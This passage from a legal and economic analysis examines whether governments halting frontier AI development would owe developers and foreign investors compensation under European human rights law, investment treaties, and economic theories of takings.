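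Preventing a catastrophe easily satisfies the first question. The second is harder for one country to satisfy, because developers could continue in the United States. Judges would probably accept that a national ban still removes some of the danger, especially if it was part of an international effort. Banning models whose weights are already public would be harder to justify. In *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004), the Strasbourg court faulted a continuing ban on a book partly because its secrets were already on the internet. That case concerned free speech, where judges are stricter with governments, but a similar practical objection would apply to model weights.

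On the third question, developers would propose licensing and safety tests instead of a ban. The European Court of Human Rights does not require a state to choose the best solution, and British judges would defer to Parliament if it had seriously considered the alternatives. The fourth question would probably decide the case. The table gives estimates of how the answer would change with the law's design.

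| Existing models | Notice | Payment | UK Act | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 12 months | None | Very probably compatible | Very probably valid |
| Exempt | None | None | Probably compatible | Probably valid |
| Withdrawn | 12 months | None | More likely compatible than not | Close to even |
| Withdrawn | None | None | At serious risk | At serious risk |
| Withdrawn | None | For lost assets and recent investment | Probably compatible | Probably valid |

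Exempting existing models has the largest effect because it preserves the developer's current customers and income. Its owners would then mainly lose future income, which the Convention does not protect. Owners of half-built training sites could still have credible claims if the government imposed the ban without warning.

A notice period, like a time-limited exemption, protects a firm less if a halt makes its model become outdated more slowly. Twelve months' notice would cover half of the model's remaining income if that income halved every year, but only a fifth if it fell by 20% a year. Notice is also dangerous if the model could cause a catastrophe before the period ends. An emergency would justify immediate withdrawal, but it is not in itself a reason for the owner to bear the whole loss, so payment becomes more important as notice gets shorter.

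Compensation need not cover the whole fall in the company's value. In *Ian Edgar*, compensation for the stock and a little more was enough. A scheme that paid for stranded equipment and recent spending, but not for expected profits, would probably satisfy both courts.

The EU estimates are slightly lower for withdrawal because Article 17 expressly requires compensation for deprivation. A developer would have a strong claim to compensation if it persuaded the Court of Justice to treat withdrawal as deprivation. The difference is small because *Booker* makes that difficult.

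A pause would be easier to defend than a ban if it ended. In the Irish mussel case, the company lost partly because it returned to normal business the following year. But in *Zelenchuk and Tsytsyura v. Ukraine* (2018), the court found a breach after Ukraine repeatedly extended a ban on selling farmland, which it had introduced in 2001 until it could set up a proper market. A pause that lasted until an understaffed department finished its rules could eventually fail for the same reason.

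### How does this differ from American law?

A developer in Europe can have a serious claim even if its property loses less than 85% of its value. Judges consider both the size of the loss and how the government imposed it, so poor notice can help an owner whose loss would be too small in the Court of Federal Claims. But a government that acts carefully can impose a very large loss without paying compensation, as the handgun dealers found.

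The choice of denominator also matters less. The Strasbourg court considers what remains of the business, which would favour a specialist developer over a conglomerate, but it applies no fixed percentage threshold.

An American owner that proves a taking receives full market value and interest. The Strasbourg court can award less, and a British court cannot award anything for a loss caused by an Act of Parliament. Parliament can also cancel a debt that the courts have recognised. In 1964 the House of Lords held that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. The US Supreme Court had refused payment on very similar facts in *Caltex*. Parliament abolished Burmah Oil's claim retroactively in the War Damage Act 1965. A similar law would now face a challenge under the Convention, because the Strasbourg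 court has since treated existing legal claims as possessions.

In the EU, failure to compensate developers could endanger the ban itself. The Court of Justice could annul a regulation that, without compensation, placed an excessive burden on them, and they could then resume training until legislators passed a new one. In the US, Congress can impose a halt and leave the courts to decide later whether the federal government owes compensation.

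## Could foreign investors claim under investment treaties?

Parliament could cancel Burmah Oil's claim because it arose under British law, but it could not have cancelled an award made under an investment treaty, an agreement in which states promise to protect investments by each other's nationals. There are more than 2,500 such treaties, according to *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026). A halt could therefore give some foreign owners claims that domestic owners would not have. But most of the large foreign backers of American developers have no treaty they could use against the United States.

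### How a treaty claim works

Many investment treaties contain a standing offer to arbitrate, which lets an investor claim directly against the host state (Eversheds Sutherland, *Sweden's Supreme Court On MFN Clauses*, 2026). The investor must come from the other treaty state and have an investment in the host state, such as shares or a data centre. Each side usually chooses one arbitrator, and a third presides. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Tribunals normally award money and cannot repeal a law.

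Selling to customers in a country does not by itself count as investing there. In *Apotex v. United States* (2013), the tribunal treated a Canadian drug maker as an exporter even though it had prepared its products for American approval. A developer that serves foreign users from American servers, with no local office, could likewise be treated as an exporter. A data centre in the host country would probably qualify as an investment. Software might too, but Lightfoot and colleagues note that no tribunal has tested this.

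Tribunals often let minority shareholders claim for a fall in the value of their shares, whereas American courts usually leave such claims to the company. The US government argues that its treaties do not allow these claims, so a fund that owns 2% of a developer and sues under one of them would first have to persuade the tribunal otherwise.

A parliament can refuse to pay an award, but the state still owes the money, because domestic law does not excuse breaking a treaty. More than 150 countries have agreed to enforce ICSID awards as if their own courts had made them. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that Spain and Zimbabwe could not use state immunity to stop investors from registering awards of €101 million and $125 million in England, according to Mondaq's *State Immunity And ICSID Awards*. The investors must still find assets they are allowed to seize, since much state property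 remains immune. Leaving the treaty does not quickly end the state's obligations, because most treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after they end.

### Two promises to investors

Indirect expropriation is a measure that deprives an investor of an investment's value without seizing the investment. Tribunals usually require a substantial and lasting loss. Lightfoot and colleagues doubt that Sri Lanka's week-long block on social media in 2019 would qualify. A halt to frontier AI development that left a developer with valuable chips and a lawful business might not qualify either.

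Fair and equitable treatment is a promise not to treat an investor arbitrarily, discriminate against it or deny it due process. Many tribunals also use it to protect legitimate expectations, meaning what the investor could reasonably rely on because of the state's conduct. A breach does not require a near-total loss, so this promise would often be more useful to a developer than the one on expropriation. Almost 95% of investment treaties include it in some form. Modern American treaties tie it to the minimum standard that international law guarantees to all foreigners, which is harder to breach.

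*Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026) suggests that companies that invested before a country regulated AI could argue that strict new laws frustrated their expectations. The argument is weak if a company can point only to the earlier absence of a law, because tribunals accept that laws change and a lack of regulation is not a promise that an industry will stay unregulated.

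### The police-powers defence

Under international law, a state does not expropriate an investment by adopting a good-faith, non-discriminatory measure for public welfare. States have won three prominent cases in which they relied on this defence, which resembles the one Kansas used under US law against Mugler's brewery.

| Case | Measure | Claim | Result | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Methanex v. United States* (2005) | California banned MTBE, a petrol additive that was polluting water | About $970 million | All claims failed | Methanex paid about $4 million |
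| *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010) | Canada ended the use of the pesticide lindane on canola seed | About $79 million | All claims failed | Chemtura paid $688,000 for the arbitration and C$2.9 million towards Canada's legal costs |
| *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) | Uruguay allowed one variant per cigarette brand and required warnings on 80% of the packet | About $22 million | All claims failed | Philip Morris paid $7 million towards Uruguay's costs and about $1.5 million for the arbitration |

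Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient of the gasoline additive MTBE, which California banned. The tribunal held that the ban was too remotely connected to Methanex for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to apply. A foreign company that sells memory chips for AI servers would have the same difficulty if a halt reduced its orders. The tribunal added that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. A president's speeches in favour of AI would not count as such a promise, but a signed undertaking to one company might.

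Lindane products made up only a small part of sales at Chemtura's Canadian business, so the tribunal found no substantial deprivation. It also held that Canada had validly used its police powers, because the regulator had acted within its mandate and out of concern about lindane's dangers. It refused to decide whether the regulator's science was right. A tribunal hearing a claim over a halt would probably not decide how likely an AI catastrophe is either, but it would ask whether the government had studied the danger seriously.

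Philip Morris had to withdraw seven of its 13 cigarette variants in Uruguay. The tribunal found that the business had kept enough of its value and that the rules were a proper use of police powers. One arbitrator dissented in part because he thought Uruguay had adopted the one-variant rule with almost no study.

All three companies kept most of their business. A specialised developer that had to withdraw its models would lose far more of its own, so the government would rely much more on the police-powers defence.

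### Why Mexico and Colombia lost

In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), a Spanish company had bought a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo. Residents protested, and in 1998 the environmental agency refused to renew the landfill's permit. The tribunal asked whether the burden on the company was proportionate to the public benefit, a test it borrowed from the European Court of Human Rights. It found that the company's permit breaches were minor and that the agency had acted mainly because of local opposition. The company had claimed $52 million, and Mexico had to pay about $5.5 million plus interest.

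Mexico lost a similar case, *Metalclad* (2000), described in Herenda (2026). Local authorities blocked a landfill that already had federal approval, and the state governor later declared the area an ecological preserve. The tribunal awarded the investor about $16 million. In both cases the government had approved the site and later gave in to local opposition without showing a serious new danger. A government that halted frontier AI development after documented incidents would have a stronger defense than Mexico had.

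*Eco Oro v. Colombia* is more worrying for governments because the tribunal accepted that Colombia had acted in good faith. Eco Oro, a Canadian company, held a gold-mining concession, more than half of which lay in a páramo, a high mountain ecosystem that stores water. Colombia banned mining in páramos. In 2021 a majority of the tribunal held that the ban had substantially deprived Eco Oro of its mining rights but was a legitimate use of police powers.

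A different majority then found that Colombia had breached the minimum standard of treatment. According to IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021), Colombia had granted the concession knowing about the overlap, held Eco Oro up as an example to other foreign miners, and never settled the páramo's boundary. It also refused to give the company more time to submit its plans while taking more time itself to draw the boundary.

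Eco Oro had sought as much as $764 million (*Eco Oro seeks annulment of tribunal damage ruling*). In July 2024 the tribunal awarded it no damages, although Colombia had to indemnify it for certain taxes (Mealey's, *ICSID Publishes No-Damages Award In Mining Company Claim Against Colombia*, 2024). Eco Oro had not proved that it would have obtained an environmental licence if Colombia had treated it properly, according to Latham & Watkins' *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Páramos Mining Ban Dispute* (2024), an account by Colombia's own lawyers. In its application to annul the award, Eco Oro (2025) objects that Colombia avoided paying because it still had not drawn the boundary, even though that failure was part of the original breach. The complaint is fair, and the tribunal admitted that Colombia might be benefiting from its own failure.

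A month earlier, a tribunal ruled unanimously against Montauk, another Canadian miner that had brought a $180 million claim over the same ban, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Achieves Second Consecutive Victory for the Republic of Colombia* (2024). Investors therefore cannot count on matching Eco Oro's partial success.

The Sanders bill would ban AI systems with precursor characteristics, and developers would need officials to explain where the limits are. If the new department encouraged foreign companies to invest, left those limits undefined for years and then enforced them, it would be making much the same mistake as Colombia.

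### Treaties that write the defence down

Older treaties, including those in *Tecmed* and *Philip Morris*, usually forbid direct and indirect expropriation without compensation but leave arbitrators to decide what counts as either. The *Philip Morris* tribunal still accepted the police-powers defence under general international law, but other arbitrators could give it less weight.

Annex B of the 2012 US model treaty requires tribunals to consider the three *Penn Central* factors. It also states that non-discriminatory measures to protect public welfare are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances".

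Annex 8-A of CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the EU, adds the measure's duration to these factors. It also limits the rare exception to cases where a measure's impact is so severe in light of its purpose that it appears manifestly excessive. That wording would help a government defend a halt, since few purposes are weightier than preventing a catastrophe. CETA also lists the conduct that breaches fair and equitable treatment. However, its investment tribunal cannot start work until every EU member has ratified the agreement, and several had not by 2025.

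Eco Oro's treaty had an annex like these, but the annex covered only expropriation. Colombia also relied on a general exception for environmental measures. The tribunal held that this exception allowed Colombia to adopt the measures but did not excuse it from paying for the harm they caused. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023) finds existing exceptions too narrow for the policy concerns AI raises. *BIT by BIT* (Omanga, 2024) studies how states could redesign treaties to regulate highly capable AI.

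As a more direct solution, states could agree on a treaty clause that lets governments block investors' arbitration claims over limits on frontier AI. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain, has a similar clause for tobacco controls.

### Foreign backers of American developers

The table shows whether some prominent foreign investors could bring a treaty claim against the United States.

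| Investor | Home | Developers it has invested in | Treaty with investor claims against the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI | None |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | OpenAI, xAI | None |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | None |
| Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Canada | Anthropic | None for new claims |
| GIC and Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | US–Singapore trade agreement |
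| SK Telecom | South Korea | Anthropic | US–Korea trade agreement |

SoftBank has committed tens of billions of dollars to OpenAI, but it would have to rely on American courts or Japan's government to challenge a US ban. Japan could take some disputes to the International Court of Justice under a 1953 treaty of friendship. Canadian investors could bring claims directly against the United States under NAFTA, but its replacement phased out that right in 2023.

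The Singaporean and Korean investors could start a claim, but the United States would have a strong defence. Both countries' agreements with the United States let a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The Korean agreement also requires tribunals to accept this defence whenever a government raises it. Other treaties give arbitrators more discretion. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* describes how two tribunals disagreed about India's security defence for cancelling a satellite contract. One rejected the defence, while the other reduced the damages because it attributed 60% of the cancellation to security concerns.

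The United States had not lost an investment-treaty case by 2025. A halt to frontier AI development is unlikely to lead to its first loss, because few foreign investors would be eligible to claim and the treaties' security clauses are so broad.

### American data centres abroad

A halt in another country could affect data centres that American companies own there. The United States has no treaty that lets its investors bring claims against Britain, Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, India or the United Arab Emirates, all of which have large data centres or plans for them. It has such treaties with Singapore, South Korea, Chile, Poland and Romania. The Polish and Romanian treaties date from the 1990s and have no annex on police powers. Most American investors in Mexico can claim only for discrimination and direct expropriation, and a halt would rarely involve seizing property.

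A company can sometimes gain protection by owning its data centre through a subsidiary in a third country. For example, if a British subsidiary owned a site in the Emirates, it might be able to bring a claim under the treaty between Britain and the Emirates. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that advises investors, notes that protection for AI data centres depends on the treaty's text, the owner's nationality and the timing of the investment.

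A company that restructures to gain treaty protection must do so before it can foresee a dispute. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after Australia had announced that it would require plain cigarette packets. A tribunal dismissed its claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights. A developer that restructured after a government announced an AI ban would probably lose for the same reason.

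### Named firms, national champions and international agreements

The police-powers defence covers only measures that do not discriminate, so a ban that named a few companies would be easier to attack than one based on compute. A government that banned four named AI developers would have to explain why it had left out a fifth with an equally capable model. Naming a company is not unlawful in itself if the danger comes only from that company. In June 2025, Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to stop operating there, citing the company's obligations under Chinese law to assist state security. Hikvision has threatened a treaty claim, and Huawei is already pursuing one over its exclusion from Sweden's 5G networks.

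Governments sometimes pay to avoid this argument. When Britain excluded the Chinese company CGN from the Sizewell nuclear project, it paid CGN £100 million, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors*.

Exempting a favoured domestic company from the ban would be the riskiest choice. Most treaties require a state to treat foreign investors no worse than its own in similar circumstances. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), Canada had banned exports of toxic PCB waste, which an American company planned to treat in Ohio. The tribunal rejected the company's expropriation claim, partly because the export ban had lasted only about 16 months. But it found that Canada had meant to protect its own waste industry, and later awarded the company about C$6 million. Even a temporary pause on AI development could therefore lead to liability if it favoured local companies.

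If South Korea stopped American developers from training frontier models there but let a Korean company continue training a comparable model, the Americans would have a strong claim unless the security exception applied. Setting a threshold just above the Korean company's model would also raise suspicion of discrimination. American investors in the online retailer Coupang already accuse South Korea of treating Coupang's Korean subsidiary more harshly after a data breach than it treated comparable Korean and Chinese companies.

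A halt would be easier to defend if it carried out an international agreement. Uruguay relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and the tribunal accepted that a small country could use the evidence behind that treaty instead of commissioning its own studies. But an international commitment does not automatically cancel an earlier promise to investors. In *Micula v. Romania* (2013), Romania withdrew tax incentives to meet the conditions for joining the EU, and still had to pay two Swedish brothers and their companies about $250 million, including interest.

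A coalition like the one in MIRI's draft agreement could prevent investment treaty claims over the halt by agreeing that members' nationals may not bring them. That clause would not bind countries outside the coalition, so if the United States and China signed but Singapore did not, Singaporean investors would keep their treaty rights.

### How do tribunals value lost profits?

Compensation for expropriation usually equals the investment's fair market value just before the measure. For an established business, tribunals often estimate this by forecasting its income and discounting that income for delay and risk. Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the result. For example, a business that expects $10 billion of profit next year, growing by 5% a year indefinitely, is worth $100 billion at a discount rate of 15% but $200 billion at 10%.

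A foreign investor can win a large award even if its business never started operating. In *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* (2019), a company had spent about $220 million exploring a copper deposit before officials refused it a mining lease. The tribunal awarded it about $4.1 billion, based on the income it forecast for the unbuilt mine, plus about $1.7 billion in interest. American courts do not treat hoped-for profits as property in themselves, so a foreign investor could recover much more through a treaty than a domestic owner could under the Fifth Amendment.

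Other tribunals refuse to forecast profits without a reliable record. The *Tecmed* tribunal refused because the landfill had operated for only about two years, and the *Metalclad* tribunal based its award on what the investor had spent. Copper also has a world price, whereas nobody knows what an unbuilt AI model would earn. Anthropic's share price would give a tribunal some evidence of value, but the tribunal would have to use a price from before investors expected the halt.

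Suppose a foreign fund paid $2 billion for 2% of the $500 billion developer. Its stake is now worth $10 billion. A halt on new models would reduce the developer's value to $200 billion and the stake to $4 billion. The fund would lose $6 billion in market value but nothing relative to its purchase price, because the stake would still be worth twice what it paid.

The interest rate also affects how much a state owes. Eco Oro asked for 6.6% a year, while Colombia proposed 3.5%. Compounded over eight years, the difference on a $1 billion award would be about $350 million.

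The breach a tribunal finds also limits what the state must pay. In *Eco Oro*, the tribunal was willing to compensate only for the unfair treatment, not for measures that police powers had excused. So if a government lawfully halted development but unfairly gave no notice, a developer could claim the income it would have earned during a reasonable notice period, but not the full value of its models.

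## Should governments compensate when the law does not require it?

A legislature can pay owners even if no court or tribunal would order it to. In the United States, courts would probably not award compensation for most of the losses from a halt, so Congress would have to decide whether to pay. Economists and lawyers have debated since the 1960s whether governments should compensate people for losses caused by changes in the law. They mostly had land and taxes in mind, but their reasoning applies to any legal change that makes an earlier investment worthless.

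### The cost of paying and the cost of refusing

Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, compares three quantities. Efficiency gains are the amount by which a measure's benefits exceed the losses it causes. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to agree on who should receive what, excluding the payments themselves, which only move money from taxpayers to owners. Demoralisation costs are the distress of uncompensated losers and their sympathisers, plus the production lost when they and other onlookers invest less because they fear the same treatment.

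The government has to accept either settlement costs or demoralisation costs, so it should choose the smaller. Suppose a halt has efficiency gains of $50 billion and refusing to pay would cause demoralisation costs of $20 billion. The government should pay if settling the claims costs $5 billion, but not if it costs $30 billion. If the gains are only $4 billion, less than any of these costs, it should drop the halt.

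This theory depends on people being more demoralised by a loss caused by a law than by an equal loss caused by an earthquake. Michelman argues that they are because people can insure against random misfortune, but a majority acts on purpose and could pick the same victims again. He offers this as the assumption behind existing practice and does not claim to have tested it.

Banning frontier AI development without compensation would demoralise other investors less if they saw frontier AI as a special case. If American businesses invest $4 trillion a year and the ban made them cut that by 1%, they would invest $40 billion less each year. But a company that makes heart valves has little reason to fear a law confined to systems that might cause a catastrophe. It would have more reason to worry if Congress seemed to be punishing companies it disliked.

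Michelman's settlement costs include the cost of settling every similar claim that officials could not easily tell apart from the developers' claims, so they could be high even though there are only a few frontier developers. If the government paid developers for lost income, cloud companies, chip makers and thousands of businesses that build on the models would ask for the same. Officials can check an invoice for chips fairly easily, but experts could argue for years over the profits of an unbuilt model. Michelman's rule therefore favours paying for recorded spending, if the government pays at all.

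### A $10 billion project

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro showed in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that if the government's decision to take land does not depend on how the owner uses it, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is not. When a new road destroys a building, society loses the building whether or not the owner is compensated. An owner who expects full compensation ignores that loss and builds too much.

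The same reasoning applies to a frontier AI project. Suppose the project costs $10 billion, and there is a 40% chance that Congress will ban it. It returns $14 billion if it stays lawful and nothing if it is banned.

| | No compensation | Costs refunded after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Company's expected return | $8.4 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Company's expected profit or loss | Loss of $1.6 billion | Profit of $2.4 billion |
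| Taxpayers' expected payment | Nothing | $4 billion |
| Does the company build? | No | Yes |
| Society's expected result | Nothing gained or lost | Loss of $1.6 billion |

With a full refund, the company would build unless it was certain of a ban, because it could not lose its $10 billion. Without any refund, it would stop once it put the chance of a ban above about 29%. A partial refund can be just as harmful. In this case, any refund above $4 billion would lead the company to build.

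These figures leave out harm to other people. If the project also causes an expected $2 billion of such harm before any ban takes effect, society's expected loss from building it rises to $3.6 billion, but the refund still makes the project profitable for the company.

Refusing to pay may also not be enough to deter a project that harms outsiders. If the chance of a ban is only 20%, the company expects to earn $11.2 billion and builds even without a promise of a refund, although society loses $0.8 billion once the harm is counted. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, argues that when the government discovers a hazard that already existed, the most efficient rule is often retroactive. Producers who expect to pay for past harm will make less of a product they suspect is dangerous.

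Refunds also weaken the incentive to choose a safer design. Suppose the company could build a safer version for $12 billion, with only a 10% chance of a ban and the same $14 billion return. Without compensation, the safer version has an expected profit of $0.6 billion, and the company chooses it. With refunds, the expected profit is $1.8 billion for the safer version and $2.4 billion for the riskier one, so the company chooses the riskier one. This matters most for bans based on what a system can do. A compute threshold would ban both versions if they used the same amount of training compute, so it gives the company less reason to choose the safer one even without refunds.

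Blume and colleagues add, however, that neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient if owners can influence the government's decision by how they invest. A developer that expects no payment might build more, hoping that Congress will be unwilling to close such a large industry. Kaplow doubts that this happens often, because the owner loses more if the ban comes anyway and one owner's spending rarely changes a general rule. Frontier AI may be an exception, since one developer's commitments can run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

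Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the result that compensation leads to overinvestment. In his model, landowners invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule. But those landowners also authorise how much land the government acquires, whereas AI developers would not decide whether Congress banned their work.

### Who should bear the risk of a ban?

If a rival's invention ruins a company, the government does not compensate the company's shareholders. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argues that uncertainty about the law resembles uncertainty about the market, and that markets generally deal with both more efficiently than government relief does. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits the article with overturning the conventional wisdom of its time and notes that its argument concerns desirable changes in the law.

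The argument against compensation can still apply in part to a mistaken ban. As Kaplow points out, a ban makes specialised equipment less valuable whether or not Congress was right to impose it, so companies that foresee one should buy less of that equipment. But fear of a mistaken ban also discourages useful products, which is a real drawback of refusing to compensate.

He uses floods to explain why government relief is worse than private insurance. An insurer charges more to cover a larger building on a flood plain, which discourages the owner from building too much there. Free government cover has no such premium. Even if the government covers only half of the damage, the owner can insure the other half privately and still ignore the part that falls on taxpayers.

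Blume and Rubinfeld (1998), in *Compensation for Takings*, first published in 1984, are more favourable to payment, which they treat as insurance for owners who would otherwise bear too much risk. They also argue that the form of payment should depend on how much owners can influence how the payment is measured. Such influence is a serious problem in frontier AI, where some suppliers own part of the developers they sell to. If the government refunded costs, a developer and its supplier could both gain from agreeing on an inflated price.

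Private insurance is an alternative to government compensation. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, discusses scholars who would leave landowners to insure themselves, which they expect to reduce both overbuilding and administrative costs. Such insurance would be much harder to arrange for an AI halt, because an insurer would face claims from every developer on the same day. Most of the protection would have to come from spreading ownership among many investors.

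The largest investors can diversify easily. Amazon and Google have other businesses, and sovereign wealth funds hold assets around the world. Pension funds usually can too. If a fund has 0.5% of its assets in Anthropic and the shares fall by 60%, the fund loses 0.3% of its assets, which its members may never notice.

Employees are much more exposed, because developers pay them partly in shares that they often cannot sell freely before a stock-market listing or for some months after it. An engineer with 80% of her savings in her employer's shares would lose 48% of those savings in the same fall, and might also lose her job. But paying the company is a wasteful way to help staff. If they own 5% of the shares, they would gain only $1 billion from a $20 billion payment to the company. Paying staff directly would cost far less, though the best-paid engineers would hardly need the money.

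### When is an exemption better than a payment?

*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) examines when the law should exempt people who invested under an older rule. In its example, a company owns a safety device that reduces the chance of an accident to 7%. A better device costs $20,000 and would reduce the chance to 5%. If an accident would cause $700,000 of harm, switching would reduce expected harm by only $14,000, so the company should keep the old device. If the harm turns out to be $900,000, the best new device costs $22,000 and reduces the chance to 4%. Switching would then reduce expected harm by $27,000, so the company should switch. A new company, which has no old device, should install the best new one in either case.

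The exemption is therefore efficient only while the harm stays below a threshold. The developer in the earlier example had $120 billion of models on sale. Suppose that withdrawing them would also cost customers $30 billion, for a total of $150 billion, and that the catastrophe the government fears would cost $10 trillion. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion, so an exemption would be better, but a two-point reduction would be worth $200 billion, enough to justify withdrawal. Nobody can estimate the reduction to within a percentage point, so a legislature would have much less information than a regulator of smoke scrubbers.

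The analogy has another weakness. Replacing an old scrubber brings only a small extra benefit because the old one already removes some smoke, whereas an AI model is the source of the danger. Shavell says that where the law previously required no precautions, the case for an exemption rests on the burden of the transition. For AI, that burden would include the trouble customers have moving to other tools. The case weakens further if the owner can reuse the old equipment, as developers can with many of their chips.

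Shavell also disagrees with economists, including Kaplow, who regard exemptions as generally harmful. He thinks their view is right under strict liability, where companies pay for all the harm they cause and can decide for themselves when to replace old equipment, but wrong when the law sets standards. Strict liability could not control the risk of an AI catastrophe because no developer, and perhaps no insurer, could pay for one. Regulators would have to set standards instead, and some exemptions can then be efficient.

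If a product is dangerous and the legislature has decided to give its producers some relief, compensation is safer than an exemption. Kaplow points out that a compensated producer stops making the product, while an exempt one continues. An exempt producer may even profit from the ban, because it keeps out new competitors.

He also insists on treating gains and losses alike, which advocates of compensation rarely do. A government that paid a developer for its losses should therefore deduct any value the halt added to the developer's existing models.

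If a legislature wants to soften a new rule, he also usually prefers introducing a slightly weaker version immediately to introducing the full version later, because the last increment of strictness tends to bring the least benefit. That reasoning works for pollution, where a little more smoke does a little more harm, but it suits AI less well. If AI becomes catastrophic only above some level of capability, a cap set slightly too high could lose most of the benefit.

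### Would a government that pays nothing ban too much?

People tend to overuse what they get for free, and governments may too. Fischel (1996) explores this problem in *The Political Economy of Just Compensation* by treating the military draft as a taking. An army that can conscript soldiers cheaply has a reason to use them even where machines would cost society less. Blume and Rubinfeld similarly expect compensation to affect regulators' decisions, because it moves more of the cost of regulation onto their own budgets.

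Kaplow finds this argument incomplete because governments do not collect the benefits of their decisions either. A department that had to pay for a halt would receive no money for preventing a catastrophe, so it might do too little to halt development. The problem is worse when the danger extends to other countries and future generations, because many of the people protected would not be paying taxes to that government.

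Companies with a lot to lose also organise more easily than the millions of people who each gain a little safety. There are only a few frontier developers, and they are rich and have good access to the White House. The Sanders bill has so far had little chance of passing, even though it offers no compensation. On present evidence, Congress is more likely to ban too little than too much.

After a frightening incident, an angry majority might close an industry before checking whether a narrower rule would work, and a handful of unpopular companies would be easy targets. Kaplow accepts that the risk of abuse may help explain why constitutions require payment when a government singles out a few owners. A compute threshold is formally a general rule, but legislators would know which companies it covered.

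Compensation can reassure people that a government is sincere about a measure. Michelman thinks a government that compensates the losers shows it believes the gains exceed their losses, and that the case for payment grows as the benefits become more doubtful. A legislature convinced it was preventing a catastrophe that would cost trillions of dollars could afford $100 billion, or roughly $750 per American household. One unwilling to spend this much might not believe its own argument. But it might also have voters who dislike giving money to AI companies, so a refusal to pay is weak evidence of bad faith.

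A legal duty to pay would also let one government constrain the next, as Kaplow observes of compensation rules. An administration that opposed a halt could encourage developers to build as much as possible and leave its successor to compensate them. If the law guaranteed refunds, every extra $100 billion that developers spent before a vote could add $100 billion to the cost of the halt.

### Paying for cooperation

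A developer that would lose $300 billion in a halt gains $3 billion in expected value each time it lowers the chance of a halt by one percentage point, so it can justify a very large lobbying budget. If the government promised to cover half of the loss, that gain would fall to $1.5 billion. Compensation could also discourage a developer from hiding chips or moving them abroad, if it were paid only after the developer complied.

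Payment might win over legislators too. Some represent districts with half-finished data centres, and others will hear from construction unions or public pension funds. Kaplow gives the example of taxi owners who paid high prices for scarce licences and resist opening the trade to competition. Compensating them can reduce their resistance and spread the cost among taxpayers, who each notice it less.

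The little evidence he cites on how compensation affects governments does not support this optimism. Cordes and Weisbrod (1979) found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states that had to pay less compensation. This suggests that having to pay compensation discourages projects on balance, despite the goodwill it earns. But compensation might do more to reduce opposition to an AI halt, which, unlike a road project, would face an organised national industry.

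Kaplow also objects that payments tend to go to the losers with the most influence, and that they can buy support for bad laws as well as good ones. He adds that companies have more reason to lobby for a privilege if they expect compensation for losing it. For example, a developer would push harder for a subsidy for AI data centres if it expected to be compensated when Congress ended the subsidy.

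A surprise payment would not distort investments that developers had already made. But if Congress paid after one pause, developers would expect it to pay after the next, whatever it said in advance. A permanent ban carries less of this risk within frontier AI, although companies developing other dangerous technologies might also come to expect compensation.

Whether the political benefit justifies these costs depends mainly on how valuable the halt is. Suppose a halt is worth $1 trillion to society and offering $100 billion raises its chance of passing from 10% to 20%. The offer then has an expected benefit of $100 billion. The expected payment is $20 billion, and if taxing to raise it wastes 30 cents per dollar, the expected waste is $6 billion. Even substantial overinvestment would not cancel the difference. If the halt were worth only $50 billion, the same offer would have an expected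 benefit of $5 billion, which is less than the expected waste.

### Is it fair to pay the people who created the danger?

A policy can be efficient and still treat someone unfairly. To judge fairness separately, Michelman borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would accept if they did not know what position they would occupy. On this view, refusing to compensate is fair if the loser ought to be able to see the refusal as part of a consistent practice that exposes people like him to less risk in the long run than consistently paying would.

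He gives the example of a man who owns a small hunting camp in the wilderness. Officials forbid travel to it, first by air and then by land, and the camp has to close. Fairness clearly requires payment. But an official who cared only about total welfare might refuse, reasoning that few people would ever hear about the case.

A shareholder in a frontier developer has a weaker complaint. The halt makes him safer too, and if the government had to pay for every ban on a dangerous technology, it would sometimes not impose the ban, leaving him exposed to the danger along with everyone else. This argument is less convincing to the owner of a small supplier who loses her whole business for a slight reduction in a risk that 340 million Americans share.

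Many people would object to paying developers at all, because the developers built the systems that made a halt necessary. Michelman has some sympathy with this kind of objection. He argues that someone who opens a brickworks in a quiet neighbourhood takes some of the neighbours' welfare without asking, much as a thief would, and that an order to close makes him give it back. But Michelman calls decisions like *Hadacheck* "violently offensive", because that brickyard harmed nobody when it opened.

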